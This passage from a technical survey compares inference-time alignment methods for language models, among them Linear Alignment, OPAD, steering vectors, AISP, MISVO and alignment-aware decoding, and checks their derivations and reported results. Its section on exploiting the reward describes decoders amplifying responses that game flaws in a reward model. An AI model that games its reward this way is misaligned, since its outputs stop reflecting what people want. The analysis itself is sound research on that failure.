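Xu and colleagues also tested Transfer Q* and cascade reward sampling, and got results that contradict those of the methods' developers. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as DPO's.

| Method | In the developers' own experiments | In the GenARM experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer Q* | 70–77% | 36% |
| Cascade reward sampling | 79% | 46% |
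| GenARM | – | 55% |

The shortened completions may explain part of the difference for Transfer Q*. For cascade reward sampling, both comparisons used LLaMA-7B and the same source of prompts, so the quality of the DPO runs is a more likely cause. GPT-4 gave Li and colleagues' DPO model an average score of 5.52, barely above the untuned model's 5.26. A decoding method can beat a DPO model that improved so little and still be far from what preference tuning can achieve.

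Measurements of speed also disagree. Li and colleagues found ARGS about three times as slow as their method on LLaMA-7B, while Xu and colleagues found it eleven times as fast. In Li's test, the reward model scored 40 candidates at each of 128 steps and took over two minutes per response. In Xu's test, a response took under eight seconds. Differences in the number of candidates, in batching and in the reuse of earlier computations could explain the gap. A developer choosing between these methods would need to time them on the intended hardware and compare them with a DPO or PPO run that had clearly improved the model.

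## Linear Alignment and steering vectors: first-order corrections

Most of the decoders described so far need a tuned model, a reward model or preference data. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) needs only a written principle, such as an instruction to be helpful and harmless. It works out how the model's next-token output should change if training could move it only a short distance, and makes that change in one step during generation.

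### The closed-form update

Let μ₀ be the model's output for the next token, μ a possible new output, and Q(μ) the expected reward if the model uses μ. The aim is to raise Q without moving far from μ₀. Near μ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

Q(μ) ≈ Q(μ₀) + g · (μ − μ₀)

where g is the gradient of Q at μ₀. To limit the distance, Gao and colleagues place a bell-shaped probability density around μ₀ and rule out any μ whose density is too low. If the density is Gaussian, this leaves a ball of some radius ρ. A linear function reaches its maximum over a ball at the edge, in the direction of its gradient, so the solution is

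μ* = μ₀ + ρ · g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Gao and colleagues call the limit a divergence constraint, but it restricts straight-line distance rather than KL divergence. Their formula for ρ also appears to contain an inverted ratio, which does no harm because they choose the step size by trial.

Without a reward, g is unknown, so Gao and colleagues define it as the model's output with the principle in the prompt minus its output without the principle. They reason that a token's probability under a stated preference can serve as its reward, and that the unprompted model is an average over all the preferences a user might have. They do not prove that this difference points towards what people prefer. The method amplifies whatever effect the principle has on the model's output, with no annotators' choices to correct it.

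At each token, the software runs the model with and without the principle, subtracts one set of logits from the other, scales the difference to a fixed length, and adds the result to the logits. The unscaled difference is, up to a constant, the log-ratio between the prompted and unprompted models. Linear Alignment is therefore close to DeRa's token-by-token decoder, with the prompted model in place of the tuned model.

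They differ in scaling. A log-ratio is nearly zero where the principle makes no difference to the next token. The scaled vector has the same length everywhere, so it can magnify accidental differences there. If the principle raises all the logits together, that common shift also takes up part of the vector's length, even though it doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

### When a linear correction is accurate

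Gao and colleagues describe μ both as a distribution and as logits. Their algorithm changes logits, and the choice matters, as responses of a single token show. The RLHF optimum then multiplies each token's probability by exp(r/β) and normalizes. To first order, this is

π_opt(v) ≈ π_ref(v) · (1 + (r(v) − r̄)/β)

where r̄ is the average reward under the reference model. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have r/β of +0.1 and −0.1. The exact formula gives the better token a probability of 0.5498, and the linear one gives 0.55. At +1 and −1, the exact probability is 0.881, but the linear formula gives 1 and rules the other token out. Any larger difference produces a negative probability.

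The linear formula is less accurate for rare tokens. If a token has probability 0.01 and its r/β is 3 higher than that of every other token, the optimum raises its probability to 0.17, but the linear formula raises it to only 0.04. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.3 is enough to produce this gap. A correction that is linear in probability is therefore accurate only when β is large compared with the differences in reward.

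For a one-token response, the exact logit offset for token v is r(v)/β, which is linear in the reward. A linear correction can therefore be exact at any size if it points in the right direction. The plain gradient of the average reward r̄ does not point in that direction. Its component for the logit of v is π_ref(v) · (r(v) − r̄), so following it barely changes the logits of rare tokens, even those with high rewards.

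The distortion comes from using Euclidean distance. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes under the reference distribution. Maximizing the linearized reward minus β times this quantity gives a logit change of r(v)/β plus a constant, which is the exact offset.

For longer responses, the correction is again approximate. The exact offset is the soft value V(sv), and controlled decoding uses its first-order term, the expected reward divided by β.

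Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) claim a similar link for supervised fine-tuning in *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation*. They derive a vector from a briefly fine-tuned model and the original model, and claim that adding this vector is equivalent, to first order, to a gradient step of full fine-tuning.

### Linear Alignment compared with PPO

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two models that already follow instructions well. For comparison, they also trained versions of these models with PPO and DPO on the 161,000 training examples in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used GPT-4 to compare pairs of responses, showing it each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won and lost against the starting model; the rest were ties.

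| Method | Vicuna, won–lost | Mistral, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Principle in the prompt only | 31–16 | 28–17 |
| DPO | 31–24 | 29–19 |
| PPO | 32–17 | 36–18 |
| Linear Alignment | 41–19 | 35–19 |
| Best of 16 | 49–23 | 39–20 |

In direct comparisons with PPO, Linear Alignment won 36% and lost 26% on Vicuna, and won 27% and lost 25% on Mistral. Human evaluators gave similar results. But PPO on Vicuna did no better than putting the principle in the prompt, so beating it there is weak evidence that Linear Alignment can match preference tuning done well. On Mistral, PPO clearly improved on the prompt, and Linear Alignment roughly matched PPO.

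The two methods had different side effects, which suggests that they produced different models. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, PPO cut Vicuna's score from 31.3 to 18.2, while Linear Alignment raised it to 33.4. On HumanEval, a programming test, Vicuna scored 7.3 originally, 9.8 with PPO and 14.6 with Linear Alignment. In Gao and colleagues' plots of the responses' reward-model scores, both methods shifted the whole distribution upwards and left its shape similar, though Linear Alignment produced fewer very high scores.

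Amplifying the contrast can help even when the prompt alone does not. The prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model won 16% of comparisons with the unprompted model and lost 15%, while Linear Alignment won 32% and lost 14%.

Linear Alignment also helped models adapt to individual users. In a multiple-choice test with 536 examples, the model picked the response that best suited a description of the user. Mistral's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 77.2%, about the same as ChatGPT's 76.6%. A step size of about 3 worked best, and larger ones did little damage. The method needs two passes per token, but running them as one batch slowed Vicuna only from 46 to 42 tokens per second.

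### OPAD: the same contrast as a reward

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, treat the contrast as a reward instead of a gradient. Their method, OPAD, defines the reward of a token as its log-ratio between the prompted and unprompted models, plus the log-ratio of the token before it. The earlier log-ratio is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. OPAD then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the prompted model. By the same derivation as for the RLHF optimum, the solution is

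new logits = prompted logits + (1/β) · (prompted logits − unprompted logits)

If the unprompted model is the reference, this is the token-by-token decoder with λ = 1 + 1/β. OPAD makes no first-order approximation, but normalizing at every token still causes the usual mismatch over whole responses.

Zhu and colleagues justify the reward by arguing that moving away from the unprompted model can substitute for moving towards the responses people prefer, if the unprompted model is poor and the principle describes those preferences well. They concede that an instruction-tuned model may not be poor at general helpfulness. Even when it is, moving away from its distribution does not guarantee moving closer to the preferred one.

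They used the same two models as Gao and colleagues and had GPT-4 Turbo judge 400 responses per dataset. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that OPAD won and lost.

| OPAD against | Summaries, Vicuna | Summaries, Mistral | Dialogue, Vicuna | Dialogue, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle in the prompt only | 35–26 | 39–31 | 36–24 | 38–22 |
| Linear Alignment | 37–28 | 36–27 | 31–30 | 25–25 |
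| DPO | 41–20 | 36–20 | 37–37 | 22–17 |
| PPO | 40–26 | 32–19 | 36–42 | 26–20 |
| Best of 16 | 26–24 | 29–36 | 25–36 | 30–26 |

OPAD beat PPO in three of the four settings and performed about as well as Linear Alignment on dialogue. Zhu and colleagues argue that Linear Alignment needs subtle principles because a prompt that changes the output a lot gives a poor estimate of a local gradient. Their results with role-playing prompts, such as an instruction to act as an experienced researcher, fit this argument. With Vicuna-7B, OPAD won 36% of the comparisons against Linear Alignment on these prompts and lost 20%.

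Another of their baselines, self-contrastive decoding, comes closer to testing the choice between probabilities and logits. Their version adds a multiple of the difference between prompted and unprompted probabilities to the prompted probabilities. On dialogue with Vicuna, OPAD won 40% of comparisons with this baseline and lost 27%. With Mistral, the baseline's text had a perplexity of 27.0, compared with 12.5 for OPAD. The two methods may have used different effective step sizes, so linearizing in probability may not fully explain the baseline's worse results.

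As with DeRa, OPAD did worse when the strength was large. On the role-playing prompts, at β = 2 (λ = 1.5), it won 55.5% of comparisons with a baseline and lost 7.3%. At β = 0.5 (λ = 3), it won 39.0% and lost 48.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far each method moved Mistral's next-token distribution. PPO left it almost unchanged at most positions, while OPAD changed it much more, especially early in the response. They present the larger shift as an advantage, because it shows that OPAD follows the principle more strongly. The shift is also evidence that OPAD's output differs from PPO's, which matters to a developer who wants to know what PPO would produce.

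### How far a steering vector can reach

Linear Alignment and OPAD compute a new correction at every token from a second run of the model. A steering vector is a more compact alternative. A language model computes its logits as W · h + b, where W is its last matrix, h is its final hidden state (a list of d numbers), and b is a bias vector. Adding a vector u to h therefore adds W · u to the logits.

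The offset lies in a space of at most d dimensions, whatever the choice of u. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a steering vector can shift its logits only within a subspace that has about 3% of the logit space's dimensions. The exact offset depends on the reward and need not lie in that subspace.

Almost the same limit applies to trained models. If tuning leaves W and b unchanged, the tuned model's logits are also W times some hidden state plus b, so its log-ratio lies in the span of the same d directions. If tuning also changes W, there are roughly 2d directions. A steering vector may therefore be able to match a trained model even when the hidden dimension prevents it from matching the RLHF optimum.

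A more serious limitation of steering vectors is that they ignore the text so far. The methods below learn one vector for each position in the response and apply it regardless of what the model has written. In the two-token example with exp(r/β) of 1, 3, 2 and 2, a single hidden dimension is enough to produce any probabilities for the two tokens. But the second token should be b 75% of the time after an a and 50% of the time after a b, and these methods must use the same offset in both cases.

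With β = 1, the best compromise chooses b 63% of the time after either token and leaves the probabilities for the first token almost even. It achieves just over half of the possible gain on the RLHF objective. If the same offset must be used at both positions, as in Cohen and colleagues' shortcut, the best offset achieves about a third of the possible gain.

### Searching with random noise

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, search for good vectors by trial and error, using a reward model but no training. Their method, AISP, adds Gaussian noise to the hidden state at every position and then always takes the most likely token, so all the variety in the responses comes from the noise. It looks for the noise distribution that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from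 the original noise. The solution has a familiar form:

new density of the noise = original density · exp(r/β) / constant

Summing over the noise values that lead to each response shows that this would produce an exact RLHF optimum, but with the noisy greedy decoder as the reference model instead of the language model's ordinary sampling distribution.

AISP cannot sample from this density directly, so it approximates it with a Gaussian of the same width and a new mean u_t at each position. The best mean is the average noise under the new density. To estimate it, AISP draws n sets of noise v_t around the current means, generates a response from each, and gives it a weight proportional to

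exp( r/β − (sum over positions of u_t · v_t) / σ² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The second term corrects for drawing the noise around the current means instead of around zero. The weighted average of the noise becomes the new set of means, and the process repeats. At the end, AISP returns the best response it has found. With one round and β approaching zero, the method reduces to choosing the best of n noisy responses.

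Kanai and colleagues ran AISP for 32 rounds of 32 responses per prompt and compared it with the best of 1,024 ordinary samples. AISP had the highest average reward in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. With Llama-3-8B on the Stanford Human Preferences data, it raised the reward from −2.38 to −1.39, and GPT-4 preferred AISP's response 51% of the time and best-of-1,024's 42% of the time. On Anthropic's data with the same models, the reward rose only from −2.62 to −2.45, and GPT-4 preferred the two methods equally often.

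In the early rounds, the added vector changed the most likely token at only about 10% of positions. The experiments show that AISP searches efficiently for high rewards, but they don't show whether it reproduces preference tuning, because they include no preference-tuned model.

### Minimally invasive steering

AISP's penalty depends on the squared length of the steering vectors, which is a poor guide to their effect on the text. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this penalty with one based on the KL divergence. It restricts the RLHF objective to distributions that steering vectors can produce, a set that generally excludes the unrestricted optimum. Maximizing the restricted objective gives the distribution in this set with the smallest KL divergence from that optimum.

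The divergence over whole responses is awkward to differentiate, because a vector at one position also changes the text that later positions depend on. Estimating this indirect effect from samples is noisy. Entesari and colleagues drop it and use the variance approximation from above:

penalty at one position = ½ · variance of the entries of W · u

with tokens weighted by their reference probabilities and the result averaged over the reference model's text. A vector that raises all logits equally costs nothing. They prove that the gradient of this penalty differs from that of the full KL divergence only by terms of second order in the size of the vectors, for responses of a fixed length.

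The guarantee holds only for small changes to the logits. If a vector raises the logit of a token with probability 0.001 by 0.3 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the true divergence is 1.2 times the approximation. If the increase is 3, the true divergence is nine times the approximation. The penalty is therefore too small for large boosts to rare tokens.

The algorithm, MISVO, starts with all vectors at zero. In each round it samples responses from the steered model, scores them, and moves the vectors towards responses that scored above the average of the others and against the gradient of the penalty. Like AISP, it returns the best response from the whole search.

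With the same number of responses per prompt, MISVO found higher-reward responses than AISP and best-of-N for three of four models on the Stanford data, while AISP did best with the fourth, Llama-3-8B. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed, MISVO did best for two models and tied with best-of-N for the third. As in the AISP experiments, the comparison did not include a tuned model, and on the Stanford data the same reward model guided the search and scored the results.

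Entesari and colleagues then measured how far the final vectors moved a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using 100 prompts and 256 responses per prompt. They summed the per-token KL divergence over text the reference model had written.

| Method | Reward of best response | Divergence of final model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | – |
| Steering, squared-length penalty | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Steering, sampled KL penalty | 8.49 | 120 |
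| Steering, no penalty | 9.31 | 162 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 304 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |

MISVO had the highest reward and moved the model much less than AISP did. The comparison disadvantages AISP, because Entesari and colleagues ran AISP with a setting that almost switches off its penalty.

Even MISVO's divergence is large, at a measured 47.5 nats. By comparison, choosing the best of 256 samples can multiply the probability of any response by at most 256, so its divergence over whole responses cannot exceed log 256, or about 5.5 nats. MISVO weighted the divergence penalty by 1, so if the measurement is close to the true divergence, the steered model would need an average reward 47.5 higher than the reference model's to break even on the RLHF objective. The best responses in the search averaged only 9.6. The search found good individual responses, but its final distribution was probably further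 from the RLHF optimum than the unmodified model was.

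## When the tuned model or the reward is not what the formula assumes

Many of the errors described so far come from normalizing at every token. Other errors would remain even if a decoder sampled exactly from the sequence-level target, because the tuned model may not be the RLHF optimum and the reward may not measure what people want.

### Errors in the tuned model

Training runs miss the optimum for several reasons. Developers often stop a run early, to save computation or because the model's text has started to get worse. Some leave out the KL penalty, so the run has no β and its result depends on when they stop it. DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which leaves the probabilities of all other responses largely undetermined.

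To see how this affects a decoder, let e(y) be the log of the tuned model's probability for a response minus the log of the optimum's. The tuned model's log-ratio is then

r(x, y)/β + e(y) − log Z(x)

At λ = 1, the decoder reproduces the tuned model, including its errors. At other strengths, the error becomes λ · e(y). If the developer applies the log-ratio to a larger model, the result is that model's own optimum multiplied by exp(e(y)), where e(y) comes from the smaller model's training.

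In the two-token example where exp(r/β) is 1, 3, 2 and 2, an accident of training that doubled the weight of bb would make the tuned model write bb 40% of the time instead of 25%. The sequence-level target would then give bb a probability of 53% instead of the correct 22% at λ = 2, and 64% instead of 18% at λ = 3.

An error of scale does less harm. If a run stops early and every log-ratio is half of what it should be, the tuned model is the optimum for twice the intended β, and λ = 2 corrects it. In real runs, the log-ratios are unlikely to all reach the same fraction of their correct values, so the errors are probably a mixture of both kinds.

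### When DPO and RLHF agree

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, ask when the two methods have the same solution. For a pair of responses that people have compared, let d be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Under the RLHF optimum,

d_opt = d_ref + (reward of the preferred response − reward of the rejected one)/β

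Their main theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if d_opt is positive for every pair in the data. The condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward to offset.

Tuning can leave the lower-reward response more likely, as it does for the larger model in the discussion of emulated fine-tuning. Before tuning, that model writes aa 45% of the time and ab 5%, although ab has the higher reward. Its log ratio of ab to aa, d_ref, is −2.20. With β = 1, the reward adds only 1.10, so the RLHF optimum still writes aa three times as often as ab. DPO's loss for a labelled pair depends only on d − d_ref, where d is the log ratio of the preferred to the rejected response under the model being trained. Training can therefore lower the loss while the rejected response remains more likely.

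The theorem is too strong, however, because the two halves of its proof assume different data. If many annotators compare aa with ab and 75% choose ab, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, DPO's loss is lowest at d = −1.10, which is also the RLHF optimum, even though the condition fails. If the data instead contain only one label for the pair, in favour of ab, raising d always lowers the loss, so DPO has no finite solution for this pair whether or not the condition holds.

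The difference between the two methods therefore comes mainly from the labels. The methods agree if the labels for each pair occur at the Bradley–Terry rates and the comparisons link all the responses. Preference data usually has only one label per pair, which makes the results differ, although a network that treats similar pairs alike reduces the difference by partly averaging their labels. With single labels, the size of a DPO model's log-ratio depends on how long training lasted as well as on β, so a decoder's λ cannot be reliably converted into a new β.

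The condition is also a poor test of whether a model is well aligned. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 can overcome a log-probability gap of 10 nats. If each token lowers the log-probability by about one nat, a preferred response more than ten tokens longer than the rejected one will violate the condition, simply because any particular long response is improbable.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can stall while the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one, because its gradient weakens as d rises. This weakening is moderate at common settings. With β = 0.1, the gradient's weight is still over half its initial size after d rises by 10 nats.

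They deliberately misaligned the reference model to three degrees, then trained it on clean preference data. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline, DPO reached length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17%. Their own method, which adds a margin to DPO's loss to push the preferred response ahead, reached 24% to 28%. The poor starting point hurt this method too, since it scored 34% with an ordinary reference model. During the DPO runs, the preferred response in many training pairs became more likely than before but remained less likely than the rejected one, which is the problem Yang and colleagues warn about.

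For a decoder, such pairs are less of a problem than they are for the tuned model, because the log-ratio already favours the preferred response. At strength λ,

d = d_ref + λ · (d_tuned − d_ref)

If tuning has found the optimum in the example above, λ = 2 makes ab as likely as aa, and λ = 3 makes ab three times as likely as aa. Amplification helps where the log-ratio shifts probability in the right direction but by too little, and does harm where the shift is in the wrong direction.

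### Ratios of tiny probabilities

Some of the largest log-ratios belong to tokens that are very unlikely under both models. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.000001 under the reference model and 0.0001 under the tuned model. The ratio is 100, so the token's weight before normalization is 0.000001 · 100^λ. This is 0.0001 at λ = 1, 0.01 at λ = 2 and 1 at λ = 3. If both models give every other token about the same probability, the weights of those tokens add up to about 1, and the rare token has a probability of about one half at λ = 3.

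Even λ = 2 is risky in a long response. If one such token is available at every step, a 500-token response has a 5% chance of containing at least one at λ = 1 and a 99% chance at λ = 2. Ratios like these may explain the incoherent fragments that DeRa produced at high strength.

A ratio of 100 between such small probabilities may well be an accident. When a token is absent from the training text, the gradient on its logit is proportional to its probability, so training does almost nothing to correct a very unlikely token's logit when weight updates happen to shift it. The KL penalty hardly helps, because the whole change in this example adds less than 0.0004 nats to the divergence. But the ratio could also be a genuine result of tuning, which can teach a model to use a format marker that the reference model almost never writes. The ratio alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

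### Plausibility masks

The usual safeguard is a mask that admits only plausible tokens. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, keep a token only if

tuned probability of the token ≥ α · (tuned probability of the most likely token)

and set α to 0.1. The rare token above would survive only if no token had a probability above 0.001. When the most likely token has a probability above 0.91, nothing else passes and the decoder has no choice to make. When it has a probability of 0.2, every token above 0.02 remains available. The mask therefore confines the correction to places where the tuned model is undecided.

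An advantage of basing the mask on the tuned model is that it keeps format markers that tuning has made likely. *DExperts* may remove them, because its mask keeps only tokens that are plausible under the untuned large model. Either mask rules out some responses that the RLHF optimum would occasionally produce, so a masked decoder cannot match the optimum exactly.

Alignment-aware decoding (AAD) depends on its mask more than most methods do, because at each step it picks the admitted token with the highest ratio of tuned to reference probability, regardless of how likely that token is. Apart from the mask, AAD is the token-by-token decoder as λ goes to infinity. Without the mask, it would pick a rare token with a ratio of 100 over a word that grammar requires, if that word had a probability of 0.9 under both models and so a ratio of 1. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Berdoz and colleagues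 got the best results when α was between about 0.1 and 0.2.

### Exploiting the reward

Masks remove implausible tokens, but a fluent response can still score highly because of a flaw in the reward. Raising λ makes the decoder more likely to produce such responses, just as lowering β does for a model trained with RLHF.

Suppose 89.9% of the reference model's responses are ordinary, 10% are better, and 0.1% exploit the reward model. Suppose also that the tuned model's log-ratios for these three kinds are 0, 1 and 3, up to a constant. The table gives the sequence-level target at four strengths.

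| λ | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | Largest possible average error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 1.0 ε |
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.228 | 0.017 | 1.2 ε |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.362 | 0.198 | 6.4 ε |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.736 | 23 ε |

The tuned model exploits its reward in only one response in 60, which a developer could overlook. Doubling the strength λ still increases the share of better responses, but it also raises the share of exploits to a fifth. At λ = 3, exploits dominate, while the average implicit reward is higher than at either lower strength.

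The last column comes from a bound in the analysis by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's responses, its average error on a new distribution is at most

ε · √( average of (new probability / reference probability)² )

where the average is over the reference model's responses. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary text can therefore be badly wrong about the text that a strong correction selects.

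Hsu and colleagues discuss earlier work that considers the KL penalty too weak to prevent this, because it makes a response's weight grow exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 148. Penalizing the squared ratio in the bound instead makes weights roughly linear in the reward, so a response that scores 1 when it deserves 0.5 gets only about twice the weight it should. Hsu and colleagues argue that this caution wastes chances to find a better response when high scores are rare, but that when many candidates score near the maximum, picking the highest risks selecting for the reward model's errors.

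Berdoz and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they searched harder for responses with a high implicit reward. They replaced AAD's single choice at each step with beam search, which keeps several of the best partial responses. As they added beams, the scores from a separate reward model quickly got worse. When they switched the correction off wherever the model was nearly certain of the next token, beam search became useful again.

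### Calibrating the weights

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, propose to limit exploitation by adjusting the weight of the reference model as well as that of the reward. Their distribution gives each response the weight

π_ref(y|x)^a · exp(c · r(x, y))

With a = 1 and c = 1/β, the formula gives the RLHF optimum. Raising c shifts the distribution towards responses with higher reward. Changing a tempers the reference model. If a is above 1, the model's likely responses become likelier, and if a is 0, the reference model has no influence. The formula extends to any number of models and rewards, each with its own weight, which may be negative. The result is called a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP.

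They set the weights using a small calibration set of questions with known answers. For each question, they sample several responses, score them with every model, and adjust the weights by gradient ascent to make correct responses more likely. This requires some access to the true reward, which is easy to get for mathematics problems but much harder for helpfulness.

Their first test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with a single letter, so token-by-token normalization caused no error. They paired it with an artificial reward that favoured the wrong answer at a rate they controlled, and calibrated the two weights on 200 questions.

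On its own, the model was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when always picking its most likely answer. The calibrated combination generally did better than either the model or the reward alone. When the reward was highly accurate, a was close to zero because following the reward was enough, and at middling accuracy a was larger. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, c became negative, because a reward that is usually wrong is good evidence of which answers to avoid.

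A second experiment combined four small language models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. One model wrote up to 200 candidate solutions, and one solution was chosen using the weighted scores of all four models. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

| Model writing the candidates | Ordinary sampling | Best uncalibrated score | Calibrated weights |
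|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Most of the gain came from selecting among many candidates, and calibration added at most about three points to the best uncalibrated score. For the two weakest models, the calibrated pool relied mainly on Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four.

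These experiments support giving less weight to a less reliable reward, but they are a weak test of whether this protects against exploitation. With five possible answers, there is no rare, overrated response to find, and the mathematics experiment selected among complete solutions instead of adjusting logits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested objectives such as safety or avoiding toxic text.

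### Correcting fewer tokens

A decoder can also limit the damage from a flawed reward by using the reward less often. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a value model to score partial responses and adds its scores to the logits of the most likely tokens, much as controlled decoding does. It adds them only where the entropy of the language model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold.

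In tests of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests, general instructions and questions about common misconceptions, correcting between 20% and 80% of the tokens gave the best results for nearly every model. Correcting more brought no gain and sometimes lowered the score. Choosing which tokens to correct by their entropy worked better than choosing by position, by attention patterns or at random. Correcting about 20% of tokens performed as well as choosing the best of eight complete responses, with roughly a quarter of the computation.

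When Hu and colleagues corrected every token, a stronger correction did not reliably help, and it made two Qwen3 models markedly worse at following general instructions. Correcting fewer tokens let them use higher strengths and get better results.

If the offsets were exact, leaving any out could only move the decoder away from the RLHF optimum. Leaving some out helps, which suggests that the value model's errors outweigh its useful information at many tokens. Such errors are likely because the training loss only requires the predictions for all prefixes of a response to average to the final reward, and many different sets of predictions satisfy this equally well.

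Hu and colleagues concede that entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens need correction, since a token that the model chooses with confidence can still matter. For example, a model that is certain to begin its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" needs a correction at that token. They scored outputs with a reward model from the same family as the one that supplied the training signal, so the two may share flaws, although evaluation with GPT-4o showed the same relative trends in a selection of settings. Because they used a value model, their results do not show how many tokens a decoder should correct when its offsets are log-ratios.

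### Whether the RLHF optimum is the right target

All these remedies move the decoder away from the RLHF optimum to improve its output. Berdoz and colleagues start from the same equation as Yang and colleagues and point out that, even if the reward is perfect, the optimum itself can favour a worse response because the reference model does. In the example where the optimum produces aa three times as often as ab, matching the optimum exactly would reproduce that preference. AAD's rule of choosing the highest ratio is meant to cancel the reference model's influence.

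The log-ratio cancels only part of the reference model's old habit. In that example, AAD would begin with b, because the tuned model gives b a higher probability than the reference model does, so it would never write ab, the best response. The first token's log-ratio depends on how the reference model would finish the response, and this reference model usually follows a with another a. The old habit therefore remains in the log-ratio at every token except the last.

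AAD nonetheless did well in practice. Berdoz and colleagues tuned four Llama and Qwen models with DPO on a tenth of the training data from each of six preference datasets. AAD had the highest average score from a stronger reward model in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On two public OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, AAD beat ordinary decoding from the DPO model in 71.5% and 75.2% of comparisons, respectively. Human raters made 502 comparisons between AAD and four alternatives. AAD won 58.7% of those against ordinary decoding from the tuned model and 70.8% of those against a token-by-token decoder.

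Part of the advantage comes from weak tuning. The main experiments used LoRA, which adds small matrices to a network and trains those instead of all the network's weights. Berdoz and colleagues repeated some of those experiments with full fine-tuning. The table gives the average reward for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the Skywork dataset.

| Decoding method | Tuned with LoRA | Tuned in full |
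|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 7.93 | 7.93 |
| Tuned model | 8.45 | 11.50 |
| Best of 2 from the tuned model | 9.04 | 11.71 |
| Token-by-token decoder | 10.03 | 12.12 |
| AAD | 13.71 | 13.40 |

LoRA barely improved the model, which left a lot of room for AAD to improve it. Full tuning achieved much of the same gain without special decoding. AAD also did worse than the token-by-token decoder in three of the twelve comparisons that used fully tuned models.

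Other results look like exploitation of the reward. On prompts from AlpacaEval, AAD's responses with the smallest Qwen model tuned on the Nectar dataset beat that model's ordinary output in 84% of comparisons judged by a reward model, but in only 44% of those judged by GPT-4. With models tuned by PPO, AAD raised the reward on two datasets but cut it from 7.22 to 3.02 on a third. Berdoz and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to PPO, because AAD relies on a gap between the models that they say PPO does not preserve. The models may also have learned to exploit the reward model during PPO, in which case AAD would have amplified the exploit.

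Their argument against the optimum assumes a perfect reward. If developers had one, they could look for the response that maximizes it, and the KL penalty would only keep the output varied. With an imperfect reward, the reference model supplies information that the reward lacks, such as which sentences are grammatical and which answers are plausible. In the Bayesian reading of RLHF, the reference model is the prior, and a prior should count for more when the evidence is weaker. The ScienceQA results fit this, since calibration gave the reference model more weight when the reward was moderately accurate than when it was very accurate.

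AAD itself keeps the reference model's influence through its mask. Preference tuning leaves most next-token probabilities close to those of the reference model, so the tokens that pass the mask are mostly ones that are also likely under the reference model. The mask is a cruder restraint than a KL penalty because it ignores differences in probability among the tokens it admits and excludes all others. The disagreement is therefore over how strong the restraint should be. Berdoz and colleagues find the usual strength too high for models with little preference tuning, while the work that Hsu and colleagues discuss finds it too low for unreliable rewards. Both can be right, because the best strength depends on how reliable the reward is.

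Developers who want to predict the result of an RLHF run have a simpler reason to keep the reference term. The tuned model will inherit the reference model's tendencies, so an accurate prediction has to include them.
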